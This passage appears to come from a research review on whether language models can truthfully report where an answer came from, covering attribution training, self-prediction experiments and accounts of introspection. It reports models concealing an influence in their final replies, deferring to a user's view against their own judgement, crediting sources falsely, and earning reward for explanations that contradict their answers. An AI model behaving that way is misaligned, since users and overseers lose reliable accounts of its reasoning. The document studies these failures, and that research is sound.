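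Another 12 omissions involved tags or system-prompt notes. In one, the question asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and a tag gave the answer as Fidel Castro. Without the tag, the model answered "Leon Trotsky" all four times. With the tag, the model drafted a closing line in its reasoning that correctly named the tag, but wrote "none" in the final version. In the other six omissions, the annotators doubted that the influence label was correct.

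In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model made the opposite mistake, crediting the information for a matching answer it would have given anyway. When the information had no influence, the model wrongly credited it in 19% of cases where its answer agreed with the information and 0.4% of cases where it didn't. So the trained model has largely stopped crediting suggestions it rejected, but it still sometimes credits suggestions that it merely agreed with.

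The training makes these false credits sound more certain than they should. Every sampled one ended with the sentence CREDIT had trained the model to produce, a claim that it would not have given the answer without the information. A user cannot tell these reports from correct ones, and the fixed wording gives the model no way to express doubt. Doubt would often be appropriate, since both kinds of error were more common on questions where the model's answers varied between reruns.

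### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

CREDIT trains the model to imitate a corrected report, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model for good reports it writes itself. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to the explanations that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave for multiple-choice answers.

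The researchers changed each question by inserting either a random word, such as "secretly", or somebody's opinion in favour of a wrong answer. The model then explained its answer to the changed question. It received a reward of 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or didn't mention one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The insertion had changed the answer in half the examples in each dataset, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get the reward only half the time.

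The researchers scored the result by the correlation between influence and mention, usually written $\phi$. It relates to balanced accuracy as follows, where $p$ is the share of cases that were influential and $q$ the share of explanations that mention the insertion:

$$
\phi = (2\,\text{BA} - 1)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}
$$

With $p = 0.5$, a positive $\phi$ corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most $(1+\phi)/2$. A correlation of 0.664 therefore corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83, which is close to CREDIT's results.

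| Model and insertion | Before training | After training on that kind of insertion | Same, on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The scores for opinions look better than those for random words, but they're weaker evidence that the models learned to report what influenced them. A model could have earned much of the reward by mentioning the opinion whenever its answer matched it. This rule works best when the opinion favours a wrong answer, as all of these did. Cheah and colleagues don't score answers that agree with the opinion separately. The rule can't be used with random words, because they don't point to an answer. On those, the models' scores improved on familiar datasets but stayed below 0.1 on new ones.

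The paper's text also describes a surprising transfer in Llama, from training on random words to reporting opinions, with a score of 0.178. However, its results table gives that score for the opposite direction, from opinions to random words. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.057 on opinions, so there is little evidence that this training taught it a general rule about disclosure.

Mentioning an inserted word is also a much weaker claim than "I would not have given this answer without it". In one example, inserting the word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer about what a character named Remy would do next. The trained model chose the option about making sure some directions were accurate, but explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't present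 the inserted word as a reason for it, but it earned the full reward because it contained the word.

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the model to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its decision. The paper's text and table give different scores, but both show improvement on familiar data. The trained models still failed to disclose the influence when they explained their answers. Similarly, verbalization fine-tuning improved disclosure in the reasoning but not in the reply.

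Zhou and colleagues tried the same kind of reward on the "RELIED ON" line, but it didn't work, and their Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.51. About 79% of the responses during training were non-influential, so a model that never credited anyone already earned the reward that often. Their model also rarely gave a correct credit for training to reinforce. The result shows how much this kind of reward depends on the mix of cases. It isn't a failed replication, because Zhou and colleagues left out several parts of the original method, including the equal split between influential and non-influential examples.

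*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a supervised alternative. Researchers erase words from the input to find an influential one, then write an explanation naming it for the model to imitate. If "hate" drives the verdict on "I hate waking up early", the explanation names "hate". Like CREDIT, this method gives the model a correct report to learn from, even if the model would never have produced one by itself.

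### Reasoning that lets a reader predict the model

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a hint to a question and have a model reason and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, hint, reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. They count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is right.

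When the simulator is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, up to ten times, until one version leads the simulator to the right prediction. The researchers then train the model towards that version and away from the reasoning that misled the simulator.

In one case, a person asks whether it was unacceptable to eat a donut her husband had been saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered no both before and after training. Before training, it noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but argued that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would therefore answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to the user's view.

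Hase and Potts score the simulator by the geometric mean of the share of influential hints it detects and the share of non-influential hints it correctly rules out. Training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. They also report that detection of influential hints on SNLI, a set of logical entailment problems, rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those figures imply a gain of at least 57 points on that set, which is above the reported range, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. It was clearly large, though, and much larger than the gain from prompting. Telling a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters exactly how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

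Rewriting the reasoning was also faster than reinforcement learning alone. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, compared with more than ten hours for reinforcement learning, and scored 81% on hints that weren't in the training data, against about 67%. This is probably because reinforcement learning has few good examples to reinforce when a model almost never reports an influence, and rewriting supplies them. The same shortage hampered the reward experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

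Transfer had limits here too. A smaller OpenAI model trained on general exam questions also improved on medical ones, from 0.25 to 0.72. But the Qwen model improved little on hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Its score for these hints rose from 53% to 57% even when it trained on them, while its score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%.

This method may also change how a model reaches its answer, as well as how it describes the process. A model trained to write out its own view and then defer to the user may begin to decide in that order. Its reasoning would then be accurate partly because its behaviour had changed to match. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, adding acknowledgements to the reasoning affected answers. When the suggestion was correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 94% after that training, compared with 87% before any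 training.

The larger problem for users is that none of this training corrects the reply itself. In the donut example, the visible answer is a single letter. The trained reasoning would help a developer or an automatic monitor that can read it, but the results from verbalization fine-tuning give no reason to expect the model to tell the user the same thing.

In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a confession after the answer, and such a confession could in principle reach the user. According to Zhou and colleagues' comparison of methods, the 2025 work didn't measure influence by changing the prompt or test for false attributions. It therefore doesn't show whether a confession that names a source would pass the removal test.

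### Training a model to name its training data

All these methods concern information in the prompt. Other researchers have trained models to name the part of their training data that an answer came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an early version. Each document in the pretraining data has its own identifier, and a second stage of training teaches the model to give the source document's identifier along with its answer. The second stage uses only some of the documents, and the researchers then test whether the model can cite the others, whose identifiers it saw only in pretraining.

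Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, use one tag for a whole dataset. They trained two models with eight billion parameters on five datasets, including medical conversations, questions about common misconceptions and examples of harmful requests. The models saw each example in two forms, one ordinary and one with a special debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The training minimises

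$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}}
$$

where the two terms measure prediction error on the ordinary and the tagged examples, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the tagged ones. A developer who adds the marker gets an answer with a tag, and everyone else gets an ordinary answer.

On questions held out from training, the tags named the right dataset about 96% of the time, averaged over the five datasets. This shows that the model can sort questions and answers by dataset, but not that it can trace an answer to what it learned from that dataset. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier trained on the same data did slightly better, at about 98%, without access to the internals of the model whose answers it was sorting. The datasets cover such different subjects that they are easy to tell apart by topic.

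Mo and colleagues argue that their models do more than recognise a style, because the tags stayed accurate when the models could reply only with the letter of a multiple-choice option. This shows that the tags don't depend on the style of the reply, but the models could still have identified the dataset from the subject of the question.

Reporting whether an answer came from training or the prompt is a different task from DebugLM's, because every DebugLM tag stands for training data. If the model copies its answer from a document the user supplied, no tag is correct. A dataset's tag is also the same in every conversation, but the same answer to the same question can come from memory in one conversation and from a document in another. Rerunning the prompt a few times without a document tests whether the answer depended on it, but testing whether an answer depended on a dataset would require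 retraining the model without that dataset. The 96% figure doesn't come from such a test, since a tag was counted as correct whenever it named the dataset that the question was taken from.

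## Experiments in which models predict their own behaviour

The removal test checks whether an answer depended on a document by rerunning the prompt without it. A model that reports its source in the middle of a conversation can't run this test, so it has to estimate whether it would have given the same answer without the document, which is a prediction about its own behaviour.

When an answer agrees with a user's suggestion, this estimate is all the model needs. Suppose it would give the same answer with probability $p$ if nobody had suggested it. With four independent reruns, the rule that Zhou and colleagues use labels the suggestion influential with probability

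$$
P(\text{influential}) = (1-p)^4 + 4p(1-p)^3
$$

The suggestion counts as influential 95% of the time if $p$ is 0.1, and less than 1% of the time if $p$ is 0.9. A model with a good estimate of $p$ could therefore report correctly on nearly every question except those where its answers vary a lot between runs. Source reports from untrained models are far less accurate than this. Self-prediction experiments help show whether models can estimate $p$ at all.

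### Predicting a property of one's own reply

Angelica Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that models were bad at predicting how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether training could improve these predictions. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and most later work on the subject responds to it.

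In one example, the researchers give the model a hypothetical prompt, to complete "Near the summits of Mount", and ask what the second character of its response would be. A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They ask for a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the word "hypothetical" and complete the sentence. Other properties include whether a number would be even and whether a choice would favour wealth. The model can't write out any reasoning before answering.

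The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six other datasets with the same kinds of property. Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

GPT-4o could have improved at predicting its own behaviour just by learning patterns in its replies that any observer could learn. To test this, the researchers trained a different model on the same facts about GPT-4o's behaviour and compared the two models' predictions.

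| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model could, so the difference can't come from one of them being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting its own behaviour was only 0.8 percentage points.

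The trained models could also partly predict how likely their replies were. If a model says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict a 70% probability that the second character is "a". On a test of this kind, self-prediction training cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely reply, so Llama couldn't have copied the probabilities from them. The effect on Llama was weaker for other properties. A source report requires this kind of estimate because the removal label depends on how often the model would give the answer.

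Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it further on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where the model's replies had changed, its predictions were still wrong almost two times in three, but they matched the new behaviour more often (35.4%) than the old behaviour (21.7%). If the model had only memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behaviour.

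The researchers suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long replies, since a model can't compose a whole review in the single step it has for the prediction. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Training on self-prediction also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, apart from one that closely resembled the training.

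Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour also disappeared on the task closest to reporting where an answer came from. The researchers trained models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure?", would change their answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Llama's predictions could still be useful to someone deciding how far to trust its answers. But there is no sign that Llama had special information about what would sway it, even after training that would have encouraged it to use such information.

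### Comparing a model with its near-identical twin

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and learned from different data, so one may predict the other badly only because they tend to write different things. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for a fairer comparison. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They also did not fine-tune the models for the task.

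One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" would be such a pair. A model's probabilities show directly which sentence it is more likely to produce:

$$
\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)
$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly its reply favoured one sentence, a preference they call $\Delta\text{Meta}$. If a model uses its own probabilities when it judges a sentence, its judgements should track those probabilities better than they track a near-identical model's.

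Song and colleagues found no evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves, either in comparisons of models' judgements with their probabilities or in an experiment on predicting words. One model's judgements matched another's probabilities more closely the more alike the two models were, and comparing a model with itself did not improve the match any further. Models were mostly accurate whether tested through their judgements or their probabilities, but a model's judgements agreed only weakly with its own probabilities, with a score of about 0.25 where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

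This conflicts with the earlier result less than it may seem to, because the models in *Looking Inward* couldn't predict themselves well without training either. Also, a model asked whether a sentence is good English could sensibly answer from what grammar books say, without consulting what it would itself write, much as Claude explained addition by the school method. Still, the twin comparison is a stricter test than the one between Llama and GPT-4o, and it would be worth repeating on models trained to predict themselves.

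### Games that reward self-knowledge

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on two games he wrote, instead of asking them about themselves. A model can play these games well only if it uses information it has about its own answers. Ackerman presented the results at ICLR in 2026.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a record of how a teammate did on 50 practice questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. A model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it can answer and pass the others to the teammate.

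Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they chose to answer the ones they had got right rather than delegate them. Some questions look hard to anyone, and a model could delegate these without any self-knowledge. He therefore controlled for visible cues, such as topic and length, and where possible for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between having been right and choosing to answer was at most 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect choices. Few models did better than chance on all four sets of questions.

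Correctness is a strict standard, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with each model's uncertainty on the original test, measured by the entropy of its answer probabilities. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models seem to have some information about their own confidence, but they often relied at least as much on how hard a question looked. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they answered them more accurately than average.

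Habits from training may also keep a model from using information it has. GPT-5 had a strong bias toward answering questions itself, which Ackerman thinks may explain its weak result. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. The model sees a question from the earlier test, but not the answer it gave, and a message saying that its answer was wrong and it must choose a different one. To comply, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

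Changing the wording of a prompt can change an answer by itself, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the message said that the earlier response had been lost. If $r_{\text{game}}$ and $r_{\text{neutral}}$ are the shares of answers that changed in each version, the score is

$$
\text{lift} = \frac{r_{\text{game}} - r_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - r_{\text{neutral}}}
$$

If 20% of answers changed after the neutral message and 60% in the game, the lift would be 0.5. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

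A model could also raise its score without anticipating anything, by guessing, choosing an implausible option or answering more erratically. Ackerman could check for all three on multiple-choice questions, in the models whose output probabilities were available. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

One check was whether a model that changed its answer moved to the option it had ranked second on the original test. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, GPT-4o did this in 73% of its changes on factual questions and 44% of those on science questions. Picking at random from the three other options would give 33%.

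A model may be able to pass this check without predicting its own answer, because a prompt that merely disrupted close decisions would also push it towards its second choice. All the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain, which fits that explanation. A model that could predict its answer should have found it easiest to avoid the answers it was sure of. The neutral message rules out some general disruption, but telling a model that it was wrong could disrupt its decisions more than telling it that a message was lost.

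The two games test separate skills, and reporting an answer's source depends more on one than the other. Suppose a user suggests Sydney as the capital of Australia and the model agrees. To tell whether the answer came from the prompt, the model has to predict whether it would have said Sydney without the suggestion. Knowing that it can answer the question isn't enough, and fewer models seem able to predict the answer itself. That answer can also be unstable. In Ackerman's results, nearly 30% of models' answers to the questions they chose to keep in the Delegate Game differed from their answers on the original test, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to change.

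### Reporting how a decision was made

A model might also describe what its decisions generally depend on, without predicting any particular reply. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. For instance, a model might learn to give the price of a flat three times as much weight as its size. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature.

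Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) write in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models reported the weights accurately and that the controls against guessing from the question were strong. The weights were random, so a model couldn't infer them from common sense about flats. But Plunkett and colleagues accept that a model may have stored a description of its preferences during training and recited it later, without observing how it made any individual decision.

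A stored self-description would be of limited help in reporting whether an answer came from training or from the prompt. A model's preference for cheap flats is the same in every conversation, so a stored description of it stays correct, but whether an answer depended on a document can change from one prompt to the next. A model could accurately describe itself as easily swayed by professors and still misreport whether a professor had swayed its last answer.

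### Predicting whether memory or the prompt will dominate

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) come closest to combining self-prediction with the question of where an answer came from. They gave Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with a false answer in the prompt, such as New York for the capital of France, and measured how strongly the remembered answer and the supplied answer were present inside the model.

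To do so, they copied the model's internal state at each step of its reasoning into a separate prompt that began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that step and layer. They call the share of steps and layers where an answer is present its dominance:

$$
\text{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)
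$$

Here $g$ is the reasoning, $|g|$ its number of steps, $L$ the number of layers and $b$ the answer. The term $\psi$ is 1 if the researchers could recover $b$ from the state $h_i^\ell$ and 0 otherwise.

They then sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high, and asked the model to predict the category for new questions. The model saw 30 examples with their categories, but no explanation of what the categories meant. On factual questions, it was right 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

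Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could match or beat the model, scoring 50–57% when given only the pair of names in each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". Its training set seems to have been much larger than 30 examples, so the comparison isn't quite even. But the result shows that some pairs of names predict the category without any information from inside the model, and the model could have learned the same pattern from its examples.

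An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added a state representing the false answer to Gemma's activations without changing the text. The share of questions for which Gemma predicted high dominance for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Its predictions therefore depended on its internal state as well as the text, although the added state may have acted much like an extra mention of the false answer.

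Even a perfect score on this task wouldn't show that a model can tell where its answer came from, because the model predicts how prominent an answer will be during its reasoning, not what its final answer depends on. The factual questions also cover only cases where memory and the prompt conflict, not the harder case in which both give the same answer.

### Asking the model whether it knows the answer

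Zhou and colleagues connect self-knowledge to source reports more directly. They use the yes-or-no question described earlier and treat a model's doubt about knowing the answer as a sign that a suggestion influenced the answer. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 to test whether models know what they know.

The table gives balanced accuracy on answers that agree with the suggestion. The three numbers in each cell are for the main test of 105 questions, the 500 new questions, and the 1,708 questions that the commercial models also answered.

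| Model | "Do you know the answer?" | Untrained source report | Source report after CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 / 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 / 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.77 / 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.69 |

Asking the model whether it knew the answer was clearly better than reading its untrained source reports only for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, it was at most 0.02 better on the larger question sets, even with the favourable cut-off. Qwen3-8B differs mainly because its source reports almost always read "none" when the user was hesitant, so they contain hardly any information. The comparison is approximate because, as before, the yes-or-no replies are used to predict influence on the trained models' answers.

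To infer an answer's source from whether it knows the answer, a model has to reason that an answer it couldn't have given alone must have come from the suggestion. This inference fails when a suggestion overrides something the model knew. Zhou and colleagues took the suggestions that influenced untrained Qwen3-8B on the 500 new questions and sorted them by whether the model could answer without them. They excluded questions on which the model's own answers were mixed.

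| Effect of the suggestion | Influential cases | What "Do you know the answer?" would predict if the reply were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct suggestion supplied an answer the model lacked | 93 | Influential |
| A wrong suggestion replaced another wrong answer | 58 | Influential |
| A wrong suggestion replaced a correct answer | 37 | Not influential |

An accurate reply would therefore give the right prediction in 151 of the 188 cases, or 80%. It would also be right about nearly all the answers that agreed with the suggestion but weren't influenced by it, since most of those were correct answers the model already knew. Its balanced accuracy would then be near 0.9. The actual score on this set was 0.66, so the shortfall probably comes more from the model's poor judgement of what it knows than from the weakness of the inference.

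Asking the model the question again without the suggestion is far more accurate than asking whether it knows the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that one such rerun agrees with their labels at a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is somewhat too high because the rerun was one of the four that determined the label. Binder and colleagues similarly note that, on their own tasks, anyone who wants to know what a model would say can run it. Self-prediction becomes useful when a rerun is too expensive or the user has only the one reply.

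### What a source report needs besides self-prediction

To report an answer's source or predict its own behaviour, a model has to estimate what it would say to a prompt other than the one it is answering. In most self-prediction tests, the question it is given contains no suggested answer. But a model reporting its source has already read the suggestion and often argued for it. It has to disregard both and estimate what it would have said before it saw "Sydney". People find this hard too. Once they have heard an answer, they tend to overestimate how well they could have guessed it.

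The model must also match its estimate to the right piece of information. If a prompt contains a search result and a user's suggestion, the model would need to predict its answer without the search result, and separately without the suggestion. It then has to report the result in its reply, which it may fail to do. Verbalization fine-tuning showed that a model can acknowledge an influence in its reasoning and still write "none" in the closing line.

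Self-prediction also can't show where the answer came from in the Paris example. A model may correctly predict that it would have answered "Paris" without the document and still have taken the answer from the document.

No study appears to measure both self-prediction and source reports in the same models. The yes-or-no question used by Zhou and colleagues comes close, but it asks whether the model knows an answer, not which answer it would give. A fuller test could start with a conversation in which the model has agreed with a user's suggestion that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The researcher would make two copies, asking in one what the answer depended on and in the other what the model would have said without the suggestion. Rerunning the question without the suggestion could score both replies. If the model correctly predicted "Canberra" in one copy but denied relying on the suggestion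 in the other, it would have failed to use its self-knowledge in the report. If it wrongly predicted "Sydney", its denial would be consistent with that prediction.

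## Whether an accurate source report requires introspection

Suppose a model correctly reports that it took "Sydney" from the user. It may have used information that nobody else has, such as an estimate of what it would have answered without the user's suggestion. Or it may have inferred the source from the visible conversation, as any reader could, because a model rarely makes this mistake unless someone suggests it. Researchers disagree about whether that kind of inference counts as introspection.

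### Two accounts of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model that helped cause the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require direct or special access. The state can even contribute to the report indirectly, through text that the model has written and then read. I call this the causal account below.

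If introspection requires a relevant causal link between a model's internal states and its description of them, one case that looks like introspection doesn't qualify. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. It was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work, so its internal states had no relevant causal link to the description.

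Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the causal account counts too many reports as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report through the thermometer. The causal account treats this as introspection, although anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

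Their own definition adds a comparison with outsiders. A process is introspective only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use without special knowledge and with the same amount of computation or less. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. This is the privileged-access account, and it has practical appeal because a separate checker could replace the model's report if an outsider could do as well.

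Rerunning a question without the user's suggestion reveals the suggestion's influence far better than any source report so far, but it requires generating a second answer, while a source report can be a closing line of a few words. Under the definition's clause about computation, a good closing line could still count as introspection even though a rerun would be more accurate.

In the philosophy paper *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova (2025) argues that a similarly lenient account of introspection leaves out what is essential to it. On this account, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour.

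### The sampling-temperature experiment

The two accounts came apart over a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

$$
p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}
$$

If there are two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the higher-scoring one 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% of the time at 1.5. The operator sets the temperature, and the model has no direct way to look it up.

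Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". They accept this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence's style, the model reasoned about the style, and that reasoning led to the report. They chose the examples to illustrate a concept and didn't measure how often the model was right.

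Song and colleagues measured it with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models, because the original Gemini models were no longer available. Each prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, which gave 567 sentences per model.

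All four models almost always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models based their answers on how odd the sentence was, which depended much more on the instruction than on the temperature.

The researchers then showed all four models each sentence written at 0.5 or below or at 1.5 or above, along with a description of its prompt. None of the models judged the sentences better than guessing, and a model was no more accurate about its own sentences than the other models were.

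This is good evidence that temperature reports are unreliable, but weaker evidence in the dispute about definitions. A model that says "HIGH" for every crazy sentence and "LOW" for every factual one will be right half the time on both, because the researchers varied the instruction independently of the temperature. Two-thirds of the test therefore pushed every model's accuracy towards chance. Comșa and Shanahan could also reply that their definition already requires accuracy, so a wrong report was never introspective. The thermometer example is the better argument against them, because a thermometer's report is accurate and requires no special access.

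### Applying both accounts to source reports

In the experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, models correctly reported "context" or "knowledge" for simple facts. Their accuracy alone can't show privileged access, for the following reasons:

1. A source report shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than what an observer could infer from the same visible text at a similar cost.
2. In the unedited runs, the expected report is "context" if the document answers the question and "knowledge" if it doesn't.
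3. An observer who reads the document, the question and the answer can see which is the case.
4. The observer would therefore do as well as the model, so the model's accuracy is no evidence of privileged access.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the answer's source is labeled. Under the removal test, an observer would also need to know what the model would have said without the document, which the text doesn't show. The argument therefore applies to these experiments but not to every possible test of source reports.

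The cache transplants add a different kind of evidence because they change the model's stored state without changing the visible words. The observer in the table reads only those words.

| Document | Stored state of question and answer | Observer's report | Model's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Paris | Its own | context | context |
| About snow | Its own | knowledge | knowledge |
| Names Paris | From the run about snow | context | knowledge |
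| About snow | From the run naming Paris | knowledge | context |

The argument from the transplants runs as follows:

1. The observer sees the same words before and after a transplant, so the observer's report stays the same.
2. The model's report changes, so it depends on something other than the words.
3. Only the stored state has changed, so the report depends causally on that state.
4. The changed report misdescribes the run that the model is now in, while the observer still describes it correctly.

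The model's method differs from the observer's but is no more accurate. One could object that the test is unfair, since a person whose memories had been swapped would also give wrong reports. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but there is still no evidence that it is ever more accurate than an observer in normal use.

The transplants don't fully satisfy the causal account either. Nearly anything a model writes depends on some internal state, so that account also requires the report to describe the state that causes it. The stored state may record only that the document contains an answer, in which case the report "context" would describe the document rather than how the model reached its answer. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim to have shown unrestricted introspection.

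This state is also less private than it may seem. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any model could take over another's conversation history and continue it as if it were its own. If the new model is an exact copy, it will compute the same stored state from the same text, apart from rounding. So in an unedited conversation, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache. An outside model doesn't have those weights, so it can't use them to get the answer this model would have given without the document.

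### Holding the words still

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler definition of privileged access, with no condition on how much computation is used. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can recover that quantity from its internal states, but an observer who knows only the input and output text can't reliably do so.

Aoki and colleagues used the definition to re-examine a 2025 report by Li Ji-An and colleagues that models could control a score computed from their own activations. In the 2025 study, the models saw labeled example sentences and had to write a new sentence to match one label. If the score measured moral approval, a model could succeed just by writing about someone being kind. Aoki and colleagues removed this option by requiring the same sentence in every reply. For 50 turns, the model repeated the sentence, received a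 score based on its activations and tried to raise it.

Four open models showed no reliable control. On sentences from film reviews, the models' internal measure of positive sentiment rose over the session, as did their tendency to describe the sentence as positive. But both also rose when the scores were random or rewarded negativity. The feedback had a statistically significant effect in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

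Controlling a state is harder than reporting it, so this failure doesn't show that models can't report their sources. The experiment does show why the visible text matters so much, because most of the apparent access to internal states disappeared once the researchers held that text fixed.

### Asking a model whether it meant to write a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports an experiment that tests something close to a source judgement. It first appeared in October 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.1.

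In the experiment, the researcher first places an unsuitable word, such as "bread", in the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model normally says that the word was an accident. The researcher then repeats the conversation but adds a pattern of activity representing bread to the model's internal state before the word appears. The model then tends to accept the word as intentional. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other Claude models.

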